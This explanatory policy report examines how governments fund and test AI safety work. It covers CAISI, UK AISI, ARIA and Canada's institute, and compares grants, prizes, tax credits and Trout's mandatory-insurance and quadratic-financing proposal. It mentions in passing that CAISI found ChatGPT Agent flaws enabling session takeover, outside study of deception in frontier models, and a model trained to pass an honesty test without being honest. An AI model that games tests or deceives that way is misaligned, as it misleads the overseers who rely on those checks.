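CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is an odd duty for a safety tester, because an alarming test result could give a foreign government a reason to regulate.

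In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them could have taken over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI has had less influence on its own government. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently run its own tests days earlier, but Transformer thinks these made little difference, and that the decision came out of a struggle among people with the president's ear. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

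The centre has also lost much of its independence. In April the White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned a few months later. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, asks two White House officials about reports of this. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, two former officials say the White House recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and prominence, but it could also make it easier for the White House to tone down an unwelcome finding.

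Some work connected with the centre still becomes public. In October, the company Scale released a test, made in partnership with the centre, of whether AI models pose risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. President Trump requested $27 million for 2027. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on UK AISI as a share of the national budget, but that is a poor target because testing a model doesn't cost more in a bigger country.

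In June a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but companies still wouldn't have to follow its advice.

### ARIA and Canada's institute

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has no power over AI companies, but its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme doesn't depend much on access to frontier models, because it aims to develop a different way of making AI trustworthy. For example, if an AI system had to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan avoids them. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would need to understand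 how the AI came up with the plan. But the proof is only as reliable as the model of the grid, and a model of how a chatbot affects its users would be far harder to write.

ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose projects and drop them. ARIA's chair, in the *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, treats the willingness to "redirect funding when things don’t work out" as part of good stewardship. No frontier developer seems to have changed a product because of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme so far, which is unsurprising because the research is far from practical use.

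Canada's AI Safety Institute is much smaller. In 2024 the Canadian government promised C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The institute can't compel companies to do anything. It needs few staff of its own because it works largely through two existing bodies, the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR. It has joined the Alignment Project instead of setting up a rival fund. There seems to be no public example of a company or government changing what it does because of the institute's work.

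### Ways to pay for safety research

Governments have used many other methods to get research done. These methods correct different causes of under-supply and differ in who chooses the research.

| Instrument | What it corrects | Who chooses the research | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Spillovers from published research | Officials or expert reviewers | Pays for work that would have happened anyway |
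| Public computing and secure access to models | High upfront costs, and companies' control of the models | Researchers, within limits set by the host | Companies refuse access, or the computers go to capabilities research |
| Government testing teams | Buyers' inability to judge safety, and harm to outsiders | Officials | Loses access, or can't publish |
| Prizes and advance purchases | Lack of a paying customer | Officials set the goal and competitors choose the method | Someone meets the rules without solving the problem |
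| Tax credits and matching funds | Spillovers | Companies | Companies relabel ordinary work as safety research |
| A levy or required insurance | Harm to outsiders, and spillovers if the money funds research | Depends on how the government spends the money | Badly estimated risks |
| An industry research institute | Spillovers between companies | Member companies | Members avoid awkward subjects or stop paying |

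**Open grants** are the simplest to set up. UK AISI launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in 2025 that offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Grants of this size suit a university group that has an idea but no funding, but they can't give the group access to a frontier developer's computers.

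**Public computing** helps with part of that problem. The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time, and *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that UC San Diego and UT Austin will jointly run a new operations centre for it. But however much computing time researchers have, they still can't examine a model without its weights.

Secure access would let researchers examine a frontier model without taking a copy. The US Census Bureau offers a good precedent from economics. It lets approved researchers analyse confidential company records in guarded rooms, and its staff check every result before it leaves. A similar facility for AI could let researchers inspect a model's internal activity on computers with no outside connection. Companies would still worry about leaks, with some reason, since competitors would like to know how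 their models work.

**Government testing teams** are expensive to run well. In July UK AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, because models often perform better with more computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A team with a fixed budget may therefore have to limit either how many models it tests or how well it tests them.

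**Prizes** work best when a judge can measure success objectively. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest that ended in 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, which made scoring easy, and the contestants' systems also found 18 flaws that were already there. The winner received $4 million. *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Congress.wiki, 2026) summarises a bill that would create a temporary federal prize programme for AI research more generally. A prize for making AI honest would be hard to run, because a contestant could train a model to pass the judges' test without making it honest anywhere else.

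**Advance purchase commitments** promise manufacturers a buyer before a product is ready. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion to pay extra for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of young children in poor countries. In return, manufacturers had to keep supplying the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Suitable vaccines were already close to approval, so the money mostly paid for factories rather than research. In July 2020, before anyone knew whether Pfizer's Covid vaccine worked, the US government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised it. The Pfizer order is closer to what AI safety needs, because the product was still unproven. A government could similarly promise to buy computers with strong protection against the theft of model weights, once someone builds them. But it would have to describe the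 product in advance, so it couldn't use a purchase commitment for a discovery nobody has thought of.

**Tax credits** leave the choice of research to companies. Trout lists two proposals for tax incentives to make AI safer, one of them from ARI. In the earlier example of five companies, a 20 percent credit would raise total spending from 100 to only 125, far below the best amount of 2,000. Ordinary matching funds, in which the government adds a dollar for each dollar the company spends, would raise it to 200. A company that makes a loss may get nothing from an ordinary credit until it owes tax. Officials would also have to decide what counts as safety research in thousands of claims. British tax officials estimate that error and fraud accounted for more than a sixth of the cost of the UK's research tax reliefs in 2021–22.

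**An industry research institute** spreads costs among the companies that benefit. After a blackout cut off power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada in November 1965, some senators proposed a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity. Utilities set up the Electric Power Research Institute in 1972, partly to avoid this. They paid dues and shared the results, which was easy because most had regional monopolies and didn't compete. When governments opened electricity to competition in the 1990s, utilities cut their research spending by about a third in three years. Frontier AI developers already compete fiercely, so a voluntary institute would probably struggle to get them to fund research that rivals could use. A law could require them to pay dues.

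### Trout's insurer of last resort

A levy could discourage dangerous projects as well as pay for research. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for any private insurer. Participation would be mandatory for any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on how risky experts think the run is.

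The United States already insures some nuclear and terrorism risks. But it based the fees for nuclear plants on their maximum power, so operators couldn't lower the fee by running an existing plant more safely. Trout wants AI developers' fees to fall when their estimated risk falls. Developers would then have a reason to make their models safer before any accident, and couldn't escape the fee by going bankrupt afterwards.

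To estimate the risk, the government would survey independent experts and the developers themselves, and pay them under a scheme called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30 percent of respondents say a disaster is likely and people predicted only 10 percent would, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1. If they had predicted 60 percent, it would score about −0.7. This rewards honesty because people usually take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the group predicts and an honest answer to score well.

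A developer would still want to lower its own fee, so Trout suggests that the government ignore the developer's answers when calculating it. However, the scheme rewards honest opinions, which can still be wrong. If most experts underestimate a new danger, the fee will be too low and none of them will lose money for the mistake.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers help to choose. Developers contribute to the projects they like, and the government tops up each project with a formula called quadratic financing. It takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots, and squares the sum to get the project's total budget:

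total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If one company gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. If five companies give $1 million each, the government adds $20 million, for a total of $25 million. Public money therefore goes to projects that many companies want, not to those that help only one.

In the five-company example, an extra dollar from one company adds about five dollars of research when all five contribute equally. Each company therefore keeps giving until its gain from five dollars of research, 5 × 100/*X*, falls to 1, at *X* = 500. The companies pay 100 of this and the government pays 400. The companies would choose the same total if they acted together, but it is only a quarter of the best amount because the formula reflects only contributors' preferences, and the public doesn't contribute.

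The fee is meant to fix this. If it made each company bear a fifth of the public's potential loss, as liability did in the earlier example, the same formula would bring total spending to 2,000. So the matching formula works properly only if the fee is accurate. The government would also need a lot of money, since it would pay 1,600 of the 2,000, and its fee income would shrink as the research made AI safer.

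The formula is easy to cheat. A company with $5 million could give $1 million through each of five friendly organisations and collect $20 million of public money. Trout acknowledges that the plan would need defences against collusion and fraud, and that both the survey method and the formula need more testing. He also wants the programme to expire on a set date or gradually shift responsibility to private companies. In his later article he prefers compulsory private insurance, partly because insurance is a mature industry that governments know how to regulate.

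### How to spend $100 million a year

Suppose a government has $100 million a year for safety research, in addition to an existing testing team. It could divide the money among three areas where there is reasonable evidence of a gap: research on how AI agents interact, outside study of hidden abilities and deception in frontier models, and protection of model weights. The amounts below are a judgement, not a calculation.

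The government could spend $35 million a year on open grants for multi-agent safety research, enough for 70 projects averaging $500,000 each. Frontier companies had published almost nothing on this by 2024, and researchers can do much of the work with ordinary models. The government should keep the scores of rejected proposals and, after two years, ask the applicants who narrowly missed out what they did next. If 70 percent of them did the same work with someone else's money, the grants probably added only about $10 million of research a year, and the government should stop. It should also stop if no developer or outside tester has tried a method the grants funded.

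**Secure access to frontier models** would get the most money, $45 million, because it requires guarded facilities and a lot of computing. To check whether outsiders add anything, the government could ask a third party to train models with 20 hidden faults and give them to company testers and outside teams separately. If the company testers found 14, there would be good reason to continue if the outsiders found four of the other six, but little reason if they found only one. The government should also stop the programme if fewer than three of the leading developers have agreed to take part after two years. More money is unlikely to change their minds, so the government would have to consider a legal duty to take part instead.

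**A prize for protecting model weights** would start at $20 million and grow to $40 million over two years, because the experts in O'Brien's survey thought this area important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Each contestant would guard a dummy file the size of a frontier model while professional hackers spent three months trying to steal it. The winner would have to publish enough of the design for other companies to use it. If nobody had won after two years, the government would still have nearly all the money and could keep the prize open. It should end the prize if nobody had entered a serious design, or if confidential inspections found that developers already had protection this good.

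Two years is long enough to find out whether the money paid for new work and whether anyone used the results, but too short to tell whether these programmes have prevented a disaster.

### Should the funder also be the watchdog?

Developers can refuse a testing body that has no legal powers, as UK AISI found in September. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. About two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the second refusal within a month. This time the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "because they’re American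 companies".

*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan said on 12 October that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to models. UK AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so the interruption seems to have been short. But Britain had to rely on persuasion. A British law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in the UK would have helped against a company that refused. It would have been less useful against the White House, because companies could have faced conflicting orders from the two governments.

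Legal powers can also make companies less open. The Federal Aviation Administration tried to collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes the year before NASA began doing so, but many pilots didn't trust it because it could take away their licences. AI developers might be just as wary of showing early results to a body that could fine them or block a release. They might also look less hard for problems, since they can't be made to report problems they haven't found.

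Combining the jobs can also make a regulator too soft. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics said it neglected safety to protect the industry. Congress split it up in 1974. A body that funded AI safety research at OpenAI might be reluctant to announce that OpenAI's safeguards had failed, since that could make its own grants look wasted.

Some regulators do their own testing without much trouble. The agency that sets American car safety standards also crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. It can buy the cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturers' cooperation. AI testers can also buy access to any model on sale, but they can't buy an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. For those, they need either the developer's cooperation or a legal right to access.

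A sensible arrangement would give a regulator the legal right to test models and have a separate body, with no role in enforcement, award research grants. The regulator could tell companies in advance how it will respond to problems it finds. It might give a developer time to fix an ordinary flaw, for example, but act at once if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Grant-funded researchers could keep their dealings with companies confidential unless they found an immediate danger.

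The main drawback is that both bodies would need AI experts, who are scarce and expensive. CAISI already has less than a third of UK AISI's staff. A small country such as Canada might do better to fund research and rely on larger countries' tests, although the events of September suggest those countries may not always share them.

### Bad choices, capture and excuses

Many economists doubt that officials can choose research well. Officials know less than the companies do, and politicians may interfere, as the White House did when it removed CAISI's director. A government can reduce the damage by spreading money over many projects and several funders, so that one person's mistake doesn't affect the whole field. It can also use prizes or matching funds, which leave officials fewer decisions to make.

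However, matching funds and tax credits give more of those decisions to companies, which may steer research away from subjects that embarrass them. Companies can influence a government's own programmes too. In October the UK announced a £100 million laboratory to use AI against biological threats. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that, since they can charge more for a model than it costs to run. Scientists who depend on the credits may hesitate to publish something that harms either company.

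Refusing all such help would be a mistake, because the laboratory needs frontier models to do its work. The government could instead insist that the companies have no say over projects or publication, and keep enough money to buy access if the companies withdraw the credits. Hiring from AI companies involves a similar trade-off. UK AISI could hardly test frontier models without these staff, but some may hope to return to the companies, which could make them less independent.

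The last worry is that a government will fund research to put off regulation. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that UK AISI's pre-release tests hadn't stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. As Westminster Brief records, she asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that discussions of further policy were continuing. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow.

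Research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also added to the pressure for action. On 29 November AISI (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The next day Burnham called for an international agreement on AI at the G-20 in 2027.

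But a speech has no legal force, and governments can discuss an agreement for years. A legislature worried about delay could set a date for rules to take effect in the same law that funds the research. For instance, a duty to report serious incidents could begin after 12 months, even if the research was unfinished.
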